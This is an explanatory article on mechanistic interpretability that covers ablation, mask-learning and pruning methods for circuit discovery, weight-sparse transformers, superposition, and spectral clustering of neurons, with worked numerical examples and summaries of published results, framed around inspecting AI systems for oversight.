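# Automatically discovered parts of neural networks: how they are found, why they can resist human labels, and what that means for oversight

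## What does it mean to find a part of a neural network and to name it?

A neural network is a large mathematical function that gets its behaviour from training. Engineers choose its overall shape and its training data, and an optimisation procedure adjusts its internal numbers until the outputs are good, but nobody decides what any particular piece will do. Researchers have built automatic methods for picking out parts of a trained network. Some find a small set of connections that can do one task unaided, and others divide the whole network into groups that switch on together. Here, "part" means any portion of a network that someone picks out for study or use. The methods often find a part without explaining what it is for, so a person who wants to check an AI system by looking inside it may find a component that demonstrably does something but be unable to say what. Most of this work belongs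 to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal mechanisms.

### The pieces of a network

Training adjusts a network's weights, which are numbers attached to the connections between units. Each weight sets how strongly one unit affects another. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with the input. Neurons that operate in parallel form a layer. The activations of a layer with two neurons are a pair of numbers, which one can draw as a point on paper. With a thousand neurons, the activations are a point in a thousand-dimensional space.

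Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step they assign a probability to every possible next token. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. It alternates between layers of ordinary neurons, which process each token separately, and layers of attention heads. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that the basic function of an attention head is to move information from one token's position to another's. All the layers pass information to later layers through the residual stream, which is a running sum for each token. The sum starts as the token's initial encoding, and each layer reads from it and adds its own output. The stream is crowded, because a single layer of ordinary neurons typically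 has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

### Switching pieces off

Researchers test whether a part of a network matters by ablating it, which means switching it off or replacing its output with a neutral value, and checking what the network does worse. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toward Transparent AI* that if a neuron in an image classifier detects dogs, the classifier should get worse at recognizing dogs without it. They add that the effect of disturbing one neuron can depend on which others the experimenter disturbs at the same time, so a single ablation can mislead.

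A mask is a list of numbers, usually 0 or 1, with one entry for each piece of the network. Multiplying each piece by its entry keeps some pieces and deletes the rest all at once. A computer can search for a good mask without changing the weights. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) uses a version in which every weight has an adjustable score and only the top-scoring 5% take part in the calculation. The search changes the scores until those weights do the chosen task well.

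Work on language models often uses two measures of damage. Cross-entropy loss measures how badly a model predicts the actual next token. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, averaged over a text. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 5% gives 3.0, so lower is better. KL divergence compares two sets of predictions, regardless of which token was correct. If P is the full network's probabilities and Q is a cut-down copy's, the divergence is the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all possible tokens, and it is zero only when the two agree exactly. If the full network gives two candidate tokens 80% and 20%, and the copy gives them 50% each, the divergence is about 0.19. A copy can match the original's loss and still diverge from it, because two models can be equally good on average and make different mistakes.

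### Parts by design and parts by search

Some networks come with named parts. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that answers questions about pictures by assembling a new network for each question from small reusable modules. A grammatical parser determines which modules to use and how to connect them. For the question "Is there a red shape above a circle?", one module produces a heat map that should be bright wherever the picture contains something red, and another does the same for circles. A module named "above" shifts the circle map upward, a combining module keeps the places where both maps are bright, and a measuring module checks whether anything remains and answers yes or no. On a set of abstract shape puzzles, eight such modules were enough for 164 different network layouts.

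The division of labour, the names and the rules for wiring all exist here before training begins. But even a designer's own label is a hypothesis about what a module will learn to do. The training data contain questions, pictures and final answers, and nothing in them forces the circle module to find circles as long as the final answer is right. *Learning to Reason* (2017), which describes a later network of this type, says that modules such as "find" and "describe" are named after their inputs, their outputs and their "potential functionality". *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the intermediate outputs of such networks differed from what the module names had led people to expect. Extra supervision and a more careful choice of module architecture made the networks much more faithful, meaning that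 their visible structure better reflected how they reached their answers, with little loss of accuracy.

Discovery by optimisation starts with an existing network in which nobody has labelled any parts. A search picks out pieces by a numerical criterion, such as the fewest weights that still do a task, and any name comes afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this as identifying the roles of network components. It contrasts this with identifying components for given roles, where a researcher starts with a concept, such as "this text is in French", and looks for the part of the network that tracks it. This second approach can find only concepts that someone has already thought of.

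Engineers drew some boundaries themselves, around neurons, heads and layers, but these mostly seem not to mark the right parts. *Configurable Foundation Models* (2024), a survey of modular approaches to language models, concludes that ordinary training leaves the functions of these units hard to interpret and localise. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads, like neurons, respond to unrelated things, and that some representations may spread over several layers.

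### Three meanings of "module"

Béna and Goodman compare modularity to beauty in art because everyone agrees that it matters but nobody can define it exactly. It is hard to define partly because the word covers three different properties.

A structural module has dense internal connections and few connections to the rest of the network, which one can check without running the network. A functional module specialises in a particular task. The strictest common test for this comes from neuroscience and is called double dissociation: damage to one region harms one ability and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. A separable module still does its job when it is cut out of the network and given an input, perhaps in combination with other extracted modules.

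Suppose a network of twelve neurons reads a number from 0 to 99 and reports whether it is even and whether it is above 49. The neurons form two tightly connected clumps of six, with a single connection between the clumps. Silencing either clump lowers the score on both questions from 100% to 75%, while guessing would score 50%. The clumps are structural modules, but each contributes to both tasks, so neither is specialised.

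Suppose now that every neuron is connected to every other. Silencing four scattered neurons lowers the evenness score to 50% without affecting the other question, and silencing a different four does the reverse. The network's behaviour therefore suggests two modules that are not visible in its wiring. Although the four evenness neurons are specialised, they cannot do the task alone. When run by themselves, they answer "even" to everything, because they depend on a steady background signal from the four neurons that neither experiment silenced.

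The final case again has two clumps, but now they are duplicates, and each can answer both questions perfectly. Silencing one doesn't change the network's answers, because the other still produces them, so a researcher who relied on ablation would conclude that the silenced clump contributes nothing.

Something close to the first of these cases occurs in trained networks. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built networks from two clumps of 25 neurons and showed each clump a picture of a different digit. The correct output depended on whether the two digits were both odd, both even or mixed, so in principle the clumps needed to exchange only one bit of information. They controlled the fraction p of possible cross-connections, which fixes the usual measure of structural modularity at Q = (1 − p)/2(1 + p), with a maximum of 0.5.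 Even above Q = 0.4, where fewer than about one in nine of the possible cross-connections exists, the clumps specialised only weakly, and specialisation rose sharply only near the maximum. These are toy networks on a toy task, and a different set-up could give a different threshold, but they show that modular wiring does not guarantee modular function.

### Units that respond to several things

The obvious way to name a neuron is to look at what activates it, but very often it activates for several unrelated things. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the standard example from image models, a neuron that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), one neuron in a language model may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Units like these are called polysemantic,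 while units that respond to only one thing are called monosemantic.

Sometimes a neuron responds to several features only because the features' directions do not line up with individual neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French. Suppose two neurons store one feature each, and the two feature directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back recovers everything. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, do not by themselves prove that features share space.

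Experiments suggest that trained networks can be like this. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained networks on eleven simple cognitive tasks and tried to separate two of them by ablation: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. In one type of network, removing chosen neurons gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00. Rotating the axes and removing directions instead gave 0.37, and allowing axes that are not at right angles raised the score to 0.47. The two functions were therefore partly separable in these networks, but along directions that do not correspond to single neurons. In another type of network, removing neurons without any rotation gave 0.59. The search required specifying the two tasks in advance, so this is a case of finding parts for given roles.

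Superposition is a different situation, and no rotation undoes it. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. A clock face with three arrows of equal length, pointing from the centre to 12, 4 and 8, can illustrate this. The face has two dimensions and stands for a layer of two neurons, one recording a point's vertical position and the other its horizontal position. Each arrow is the direction of one feature. When a feature is present at strength 1, the state of the layer moves one arrow's length in that direction. To read a feature back, one measures how far the state lies along its arrow.

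When only the 12 o'clock feature is present, the readings are 1 for that feature and −½ for the other two, because the arrows are 120 degrees apart. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, which makes all three readings correct. When the features at 12 and 4 are both present, each reads ½ instead of 1. When all three are present equally, the arrows cancel and the state is at the centre of the clock, the same place as when no feature is present. No method of reading can tell those two cases apart, as Shi and colleagues point out. The up-down neuron's activation changes with all three features, so anyone who tries to label it will find a mixture.

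The arrangement works best when features are rare, because they then seldom interfere with each other. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to pass five features of differing importance through two dimensions. When features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. The researchers said it was very unclear how far these results carry over to real networks. If they do, deleting one neuron damages every feature that uses it, and anyone searching for parts has to look for directions or combinations of weights.

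### Finding, using, naming, explaining

Finding the part of a network that does arithmetic is easily mistaken for understanding how the network does arithmetic. Getting from one to the other involves four separate achievements, and each needs its own evidence.

Finding a part of a neural network means that a procedure picks it out and that the choice is better than an arbitrary one. The evidence is a comparison with something that should fail, such as a random selection of the same size. Such controls matter because a search over masks can find subnetworks that perform well even in an untrained network with random weights. Béna and Goodman therefore checked that their masks did substantially better on trained networks before interpreting them.

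People can use a part without knowing what it does. The part only has to work on inputs that played no role in the search, whether alone, in place of the original, or together with other parts. Mixture-of-experts models routinely run on selected parts, sending each token to a few of many small subnetworks. A working part does not establish how the full network did the same job, and Shi and colleagues warn that a substitute can preserve a model's behaviour without reproducing its original computation.

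A name, or label, is a short description in human terms of when a part is active or what it does. A good label lets a reader who has no other information predict which new inputs will activate the part, or what will go wrong if the part is removed. Sounding right is weak evidence for a label, because people can find plausible descriptions even for directions chosen at random. Sharkey and colleagues complain that their field has commonly treated such hypotheses as conclusions.

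Explaining why a part works means saying how its weights turn inputs into outputs. *Zoom In* (2020) set out to do this for circuits, small parts of a network that each carry out one behaviour. It argued that the weights contain meaningful algorithms, which people can read from the connections between neurons. An explanation has to be tested on more than the data that suggested it. A good one predicts how new interventions will affect both the inside of the network and its output. It may even let someone build the part by hand. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which researchers replaced the curve detectors in an image network with simple handmade versions to test their understanding of them.

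## How does pruning find a smaller working network inside a larger one?

Engineers first pruned neural networks to reduce the computation they required. In 1990 Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla published *Optimal Brain Damage*, a method for deleting the weights whose removal would least harm a network's performance. In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork that could learn the task about as well as the full network if trained alone from the same initial weights. The goal in both cases was a small network that does everything the large one does. A third line of work, which grew in the early 2020s, uses pruning to isolate a single behaviour and discard the rest.

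People who compress a network usually prune a little, retrain the surviving weights to repair the damage, and repeat. Retraining doesn't suit the study of how the original network works, because the retrained weights might learn a new way to do the job. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) therefore left every surviving weight of their image networks unchanged, so that anything they extracted was already in the original. They ranked the pieces of the network by estimated importance and kept the highest-ranked ones. For one feature in the image classifier AlexNet, 13 of the 12,864 small filters leading up to it were enough to produce activations that closely tracked the original's. This was a favourable case, and other features degraded quickly as pruning went on.

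### Learning a mask

Nobody can test every possible subset of a network's parts. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that researchers often use for these experiments, has 144 attention heads, which alone allow more than 10⁴³ combinations. An earlier automatic method, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and checks the damage after each removal. This is slow and can miss dependencies between pieces. Mask learning uses gradient descent, the procedure that trained the network, to adjust all the choices about what to keep or remove at the same time.

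The researcher first chooses what kind of piece to prune, which can be single weights, nodes (units such as neurons or attention heads) or edges (the connections between nodes). The researcher then freezes the network's weights and gives each piece a mask value.

Gradient descent adjusts values in small steps, but a switch that is either on or off can't move by a small amount. The usual remedy is to relax the mask by allowing values between 0 and 1, so that a piece at 0.7 is mostly present. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, draw each mask value at random from an adjustable distribution. They stretch its range so that it runs from −0.1 to 1.1, then set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, so many draws are exactly 0 or 1. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*,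 instead keep the switch strictly on or off when running the network, and substitute a smooth curve for it only when calculating the direction of each step.

The search then minimises

total = task loss + price × (sum of the mask values).

The task loss can be the cross-entropy on the right answers, which favours a part that is good at the task, or the KL divergence from the full network, which favours a part that copies the full network, including its mistakes. The second term adds a penalty for every piece kept. Without that penalty, pieces that do no harm could stay in.

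At the end, the researcher rounds the masks, for instance by keeping everything above 0.5, and tests the result on fresh examples. Rounding can change the behaviour, since the search never ran that exact network. Gao and colleagues found that the number of pieces at the end of training could be far from the number needed, so they search again for the cut-off that just meets their target loss.

### How the price sets the boundary

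Suppose three pieces contribute 6, 3 and 1 to an output that should be 10. The loss is the squared error plus a penalty for each piece kept.

| Pieces kept | Squared error | Total at a price of 2 | Total at a price of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3 and 1 | 0 | 6 | **1.5** |
| 6 and 3 | 1 | **5** | 2 |
| 6 and 1 | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| 6 only | 16 | 18 | 16.5 |

With a penalty of 2 per piece, the best part has two pieces, and with a penalty of 0.5 it has all three. The change happens at a penalty of exactly 1, because that is how much error the smallest piece prevents. Above 15, the best part has only the largest piece, and above 84 it is empty.

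The relaxed search reaches the same answers. Suppose the two larger pieces are fully on and the third has a mask value of m. The error is then (1 − m)², and the penalty for the third piece is the penalty rate times m. At a rate of 2, the total is lowest at m = 0. At a rate of 0.5, it is lowest at m = 0.75, which rounds up to 1.

The example also shows why scoring pieces one at a time can be misleading. Removing the 3 alone adds 9 to the error and removing the 1 alone adds 1, but removing both adds 16 rather than 10.

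The network itself doesn't determine whether the penalty for size should be 2 or 0.5, so the boundary of the part is partly the researcher's decision. In many methods, the researcher sets a target instead of choosing the penalty directly. Bhaskar and colleagues set a target for the share of connections to remove, and the penalty adjusts automatically during the search. Gao and colleagues fix the acceptable loss and look for the smallest part that meets it. In both cases, a different target would give a different part.

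### What takes the place of a removed piece

When pruning deletes a piece of the network, it has to replace that piece's output with some number, because the rest of the network still takes it as input. Suppose a neuron's activation is 7 when a line of code opened a string with a single quotation mark and 9 when it used a double quotation mark, and the two cases are equally common.

Zero ablation sets the neuron to 0. This removes the difference between 7 and 9, which carries the information, but it also removes a constant of about 8 that later layers always received during training. Any damage might come from the missing constant. Mean ablation holds the neuron at its average of 8, which removes only the information. The choice of method can determine whether a part works at all. The four evenness neurons from the earlier example would fail if the rest of the network were zero-ablated but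 pass if it were mean-ablated, because they need the background signal that mean ablation supplies.

Counterfactual ablation, also known as interchange ablation, replaces an activation with the one the network produces on a second, altered prompt. If the altered prompt uses the other kind of quotation mark, a neuron at 7 is set to 9. The network really produces 9, which is an advantage over 8. The weakness is that the ablation preserves anything the two prompts have in common, so the pieces that handle it look dispensable. Gao and colleagues encountered this problem in a task about the type of a variable. Both prompts in each pair used the same variable name, so counterfactual ablation failed to identify the pieces that carry the name to where the model uses it.

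They chose mean ablation, which holds each removed piece at its average value, and they concede that this test is lenient. A stricter test would let each supposedly irrelevant piece take any value that it takes on ordinary text. In early trials, this stricter test was much harder for their circuits to pass.

### Pruning connections

Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, puts its masks on the connections between attention heads and layers of neurons. Normally every component takes its input from the same running sum of earlier outputs, the residual stream. To give each component its own selection of inputs, the method instead stores every earlier output separately and adds up the ones selected for that component, which takes a lot of memory.

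The main tests used GPT-2 Small and counterfactual ablation. In one task, the model had to supply the recipient's name in a sentence where one named person gives something to another. The researchers compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and with edge attribution patching, which estimates the importance of all edges at once from gradients. Each method removed about 96.6% of the edges, using 200 examples. ACDC took over five hours and ended with a KL divergence of 0.92 from the full model. Attribution patching took 21 seconds and scored 3.47. Edge Pruning took 46 minutes and scored 0.25. Choosing randomly between the two names would score 0.69, so only the Edge Pruning circuit was a useful copy of the model. Edge Pruning could also match ACDC's best circuits with 2.65 times fewer edges.

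Nobody knows the right edges in GPT-2, so these comparisons can't show that Edge Pruning finds them. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore also tested the method on two small transformers that a compiler called Tracr had built from known programs. One reverses a list, and the other tracks what fraction of the letters so far are x. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits perfectly. A good method should pass this test, but compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, so passing is only weak evidence that the method works on GPT-2.

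The largest test used CodeLlama-13B, a model about a hundred times bigger, on true-or-false logic expressions. The full model has 3,872,820 edges at this level of detail. When the prompt gave instructions, a circuit of 1,041 edges reached 79.25% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt gave worked examples instead, a circuit of 1,464 edges reached 87.25%, compared with 89.25%. The two circuits shared 653 edges, which suggests that the model handles both kinds of prompt with much of the same machinery. Although each circuit was nearly as accurate as the full model, it gave the same answer only about nine times in ten. A thousand edges are still too many to read, and Bhaskar and colleagues examined only one small region by hand, leaving the rest unexplained.

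### Pruning nodes

An edge in that method joins whole attention heads or whole layers of neurons, so keeping one edge can mean keeping thousands of neurons. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) put masks on nodes of every size, from entire blocks down to single neurons, in the same search. Switching off a block switches off everything inside it. Each size has its own penalty, because a single penalty would treat the loss of a whole block like the loss of one neuron.

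On the task with the two names, their circuit kept 21 of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads, while Edge Pruning kept 41 and attribution patching kept 116. Their circuit also kept all 12 layers of ordinary neurons and about two-thirds of the hidden neurons in them. For a task about choosing "he" or "she" to fit a first name, it needed only three of those layers and under 4% of the hidden neurons. Their search used 6.3 GB of memory, compared with 33 GB for Edge Pruning and 73 GB for attribution patching.

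The smaller circuit matched the full model less closely on the names task, with a KL divergence of 0.60 against 0.36 for Edge Pruning. It still preferred the right name by about as wide a margin as the full model, so most of the divergence probably comes from the probabilities of other words. On a third task, which asks for a year later than a given one, node pruning found a circuit that was both smaller (28 heads against 74) and closer to the full model (a divergence of 0.006 against 0.039). That circuit also scored slightly higher than the full model, which would be a bonus for compression but is a small error in a description of the full model.

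Haider and colleagues say that comparing the methods by number of attention heads is not entirely fair, because the edge methods were not designed to remove nodes. Their own method identifies which nodes matter but not which of them exchange signals.

Three methods found 21, 41 and 116 important heads in the same model for the same task. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied how such choices affect whether two models appear to share a circuit. They trained transformers to predict steps of simple logical proofs, fixing most of the weights at zero in some models. The circuits' connections overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than they would by chance. Their ten top-ranked attention heads overlapped a lot, but much of that came from the rule for breaking ties between heads with equal scores, and the overlap fell sharply when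 ties were broken at random.

### Training a network that prunes well

All of these searches work with the network as it is. If training has spread a behaviour over thousands of connections, even the best mask will be large. Gao and colleagues changed the training instead. They forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero throughout training, so each neuron could connect to only a few others and training could not spread a concept widely.

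After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually keeps fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A milder limit allows about a quarter of the activations at any one place in the network to be nonzero. The models are small and were trained only on Python code.

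To measure how tangled the models were, the researchers wrote 20 tasks by hand, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. In one, the model must choose whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Others depend on whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, or whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, the researchers used mask learning to search for the smallest set of nodes that reached a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%. They held all other nodes at their average activation. Their main measure of interpretability was the number of edges between the surviving nodes.

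The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with a similar loss on the training text, and the gap held at every task loss the researchers set as a target. Learned masks also found much smaller circuits than simply ranking nodes by estimated importance did.

The smallest circuits are small enough to read. The circuit that matches a closing quotation mark to its opening one has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron activates at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark. The circuit's four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses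 9 of them.

The bracket circuit let researchers predict mistakes on inputs that had played no part in finding it. In this circuit, one attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to mean a list inside a list. Suppose each open bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets in ten tokens average 0.2, which is correctly above the threshold, but two in forty tokens average 0.05, so a long nested list should look like a flat one. When the researchers tried long lists, the full sparse model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also make the sparse model mistake a flat list for a nested one by putting stray open brackets in a comment before it.

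However, the team interpreted just three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. Each took about a day of a researcher's time, including removing leftover nodes by hand, and the team only partly explained the third, which handles variable types. In the harder tasks, many nodes still take part in several jobs. Even so, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) argues that single weights in weight-sparse models can have meanings.

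### Removing the circuit

A circuit that works alone may still have a duplicate elsewhere in the network, like the twin clumps described earlier, so Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test. When they ablated only the few nodes in the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

That result may not carry over to other models. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, trained a weight-sparse version of GPT-2 Small on ordinary web text and ran both tests on four tasks. On two of the tasks, removing the circuit barely changed performance or slightly improved it. Only about 68% of this model's main weights were zero, far fewer than in OpenAI's sparsest models, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that the earlier result depends on extreme sparsity, simple tasks, or both. A post on the forum LessWrong,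 *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, also questions whether circuits that pass both tests compute the answer as the full model does.

### What sparsity costs

For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives both smaller circuits and better predictions. But Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge.

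The bigger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Much of this gap comes from hardware. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication are about 16 times faster than the rest of the chip. Better software could close some of the gap, but Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models of this kind will never be as efficient as dense ones, and they rule out training a frontier model this way. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds that there is "no guarantee" that the approach will extend to more capable systems.

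### Getting back to existing models

An overseer will mostly deal with dense models that someone else has already trained. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt to link a sparse model to an existing dense one, using what they call bridges. They trained the sparse model with a pair of translators before every layer. One translator converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other does the reverse. The training loss penalised inaccurate translations. It also penalised differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids, which start in one model and switch to the other partway through.

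If the bridges work, a researcher can find a meaningful node in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change into the dense model. The team tried this twice on a four-layer dense model. First, they shifted a sparse node that tracks the type of quotation mark from "double" towards "single", and the dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. Then they changed a node that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the effect was in the expected direction but weaker. These tests are a proof of concept, since they cover only two hand-picked nodes in a tiny model. They show that the sparse model's node corresponds to something the dense model uses, but they don't show that the two models run the same algorithm.

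Other researchers start from a dense model and make it sparse. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, retrained existing models so that attention heads link far fewer pairs of tokens. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 0.44% of these links remained active, while the loss rose only from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits for particular tasks then needed up to 100 times fewer edges. Yan and colleagues leave attention patterns alone and rewrite each weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. They replaced all 48 of the main matrices in GPT-2 Small and fine-tuned the result to a loss of 3.44. A model they trained sparse from the beginning reached 3.45 but used about 140 times as much text.

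Both methods take far less computation than starting again, but both adjust the weights, which Hamblin and colleagues ruled out. A circuit found afterwards belongs to the adjusted model, and the original may have worked differently even if its loss was similar. Dense models may also need less untangling than the 16-fold gap suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that in ordinary language models, circuits made of plain neurons are as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to re-express activations as a few active features.

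## How can neurons be sorted into groups without naming the tasks first?

A mask search needs a task, and it finds only the part of the network that serves that task. Repeating the search for every task would not divide up the whole network, because nobody has a complete list of tasks and the parts for different tasks may overlap. Clustering instead assigns every neuron to a group first, and researchers then investigate what each group does. They mostly group neurons either by the strength of the connections between them, which can be read from the weights, or by the neurons' tendency to be active on the same inputs, which can be measured only by running the network.

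### Grouping by connection strength

The first approach treats each neuron as a point and each weight as a link between two points. The strength of a link is the absolute value of the weight, so a connection that strongly suppresses a neuron counts as much as one that strongly excites it. A good division keeps strong links inside groups and cuts only weak ones. The usual score is the normalised cut. It is calculated by dividing the total strength of the links leaving each group by the total link strength of the group's members, then adding these fractions together. A lower score is better.

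Suppose four neurons form a chain in which the link a–b has strength 5, b–c has strength 1 and c–d has strength 5. The total link strength is 5 each for a and d, and 6 each for b and c. If the groups are {a, b} and {c, d}, only the weak link crosses between them, and each group has a total of 11. The score is 1/11 + 1/11, or about 0.18. If the groups are {a, c} and {b, d}, every link crosses, and the score is 11/11 + 11/11 = 2. Dividing the score by the number of groups gives the average share of link strength that leaves a group, which is 9% for the first grouping and 100% for the second.

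Dividing by the totals keeps the method from simply splitting off a weakly linked neuron. Suppose a fifth neuron, e, is linked only to d, with strength 0.5. Putting e in its own group cuts only the weakest link in the network, but that link is all of e's link strength, so the group adds the maximum of 1 to the score.

A real network has too many possible divisions to try them all, so spectral clustering solves an easier problem first. It gives each neuron a position on a line so that strongly linked neurons are close together, then groups neurons that are near each other. In the four-neuron chain, the positions are 6, 5, −5 and −6. For each neuron, the weighted average position of the neurons linked to it is five-sixths of its own position. For b, the average is (5 × 6 + 1 × −5)/6, or 25/6, which is five-sixths of 5. The algorithm cuts the chain at the wide gap between 5 and −5. To find more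 groups, it uses more than one dimension.

### Do trained networks divide well?

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, divided the neurons of each image classifier into 12 groups and scored the division. A lower score means a better division, but any network with some large and some small weights will divide better than a uniform one, so a low score alone is weak evidence that training arranged the weights into groups. The researchers therefore shuffled the weights within each layer, clustered the shuffled network, and repeated this 50 or 100 times. If training had arranged the large weights in no particular way, the real network should score about the same as its shuffled copies.

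| Network | Score after training | Average score when shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, handwritten digits | 10.02 | 10.17 |
| The same, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| The same, pruned and trained with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 |
| Small convolutional network, digits, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 |
| VGG-16, photographs | 7.80 | 8.21 |
| ResNet-50, photographs | 4.13 | 4.19 |

Dropout switches off random neurons at every training step. Convolutional networks, such as VGG-16 and ResNet-50, slide small filters across an image. The plain networks in the first three rows scored better than all 50 of their shuffled copies in every training run, and each of the six large photograph classifiers scored better than at least 99 of its 100. Training evidently arranges the weights into groups, but the groups are far from separate. A score of 8.35 with 12 groups means that about 70% of a typical group's link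 strength goes to other groups.

There were exceptions. None of the small convolutional networks beat its shuffled copies after pruning. When the researchers asked for two groups instead of 12, none of the plain networks did either. They saw similar results with four, seven and ten groups.

To find out where the grouping comes from, Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of random dots with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing and divided into groups no better than their shuffled copies. With 3,000 images, the networks trained without dropout memorised every label, and all ten divided better than their shuffled copies. So the groups form as a network learns, whatever it learns. Random labels have no meaningful sub-tasks, so a network can form groups that have no sensible names.

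Another experiment tested the idea that different groups handle different kinds of input. The researchers trained networks on a mixture of two tasks, classifying pictures of digits and counting vertical lines in other pictures. If each kind of picture had its own group, these networks should have divided into groups better than networks trained on either kind alone, but their scores fell between the two. The idea that groups carry out separate steps of one calculation got somewhat more support. Networks that had to add two different digits beat their shuffled copies by a wider margin than networks that saw two examples of the same digit.

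### What the groups do

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) grouped neurons using either the network's weights or correlations between the neurons' activations. To test whether each group had its own function, they compared it with 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer.

They first removed each group and measured the drop in accuracy. In every kind of network they tested this way, more groups caused an unusually large drop than chance would predict. But the average group did not always matter more than a random set of neurons. On a scale where 1 means the same damage as removing a random set, groups formed from the weights of the whole network averaged 1.21 in VGG-16 but only 0.68 in a smaller network of the same family. Clustering seems to find a few groups that matter a lot and many that matter less than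 a random set.

The groups rarely specialised in particular classes of image, and the damage was usually spread more evenly across classes than for random sets. When the researchers used optimisation to create an image that excited a whole group at once, they usually succeeded better than with random sets, by roughly 10 to 20% in the large VGG networks. The neurons in a group therefore appear to respond to related visual patterns, but those patterns don't correspond to the categories people trained the network to report.

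Groups formed from weights did about as well as groups formed from activations, which is surprising because weights contain no direct information about what the network does with any image. Hod and colleagues recommend the method for screening, to find groups that deserve a closer look. It doesn't identify a group's sub-task or show how the groups work together.

### Recovering a known structure

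In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) used tasks with a known structure to measure how often clustering finds the right groups. Most were logic functions built from AND, OR and NOT, with sub-functions that the researchers had chosen.

In one task, the first two outputs depend only on the first two inputs, and the last two outputs only on the last two inputs. The researchers trained networks to compute this, then measured the strength of the paths from each input to each output by multiplying the absolute values of the weights along every path. The relevant paths were clearly stronger in networks with one hidden layer, but not in networks with two or three. The outputs were still always right, so the irrelevant paths presumably cancel each other out. Measures that ignore signs, including this one and the normalised cut, can't detect that.

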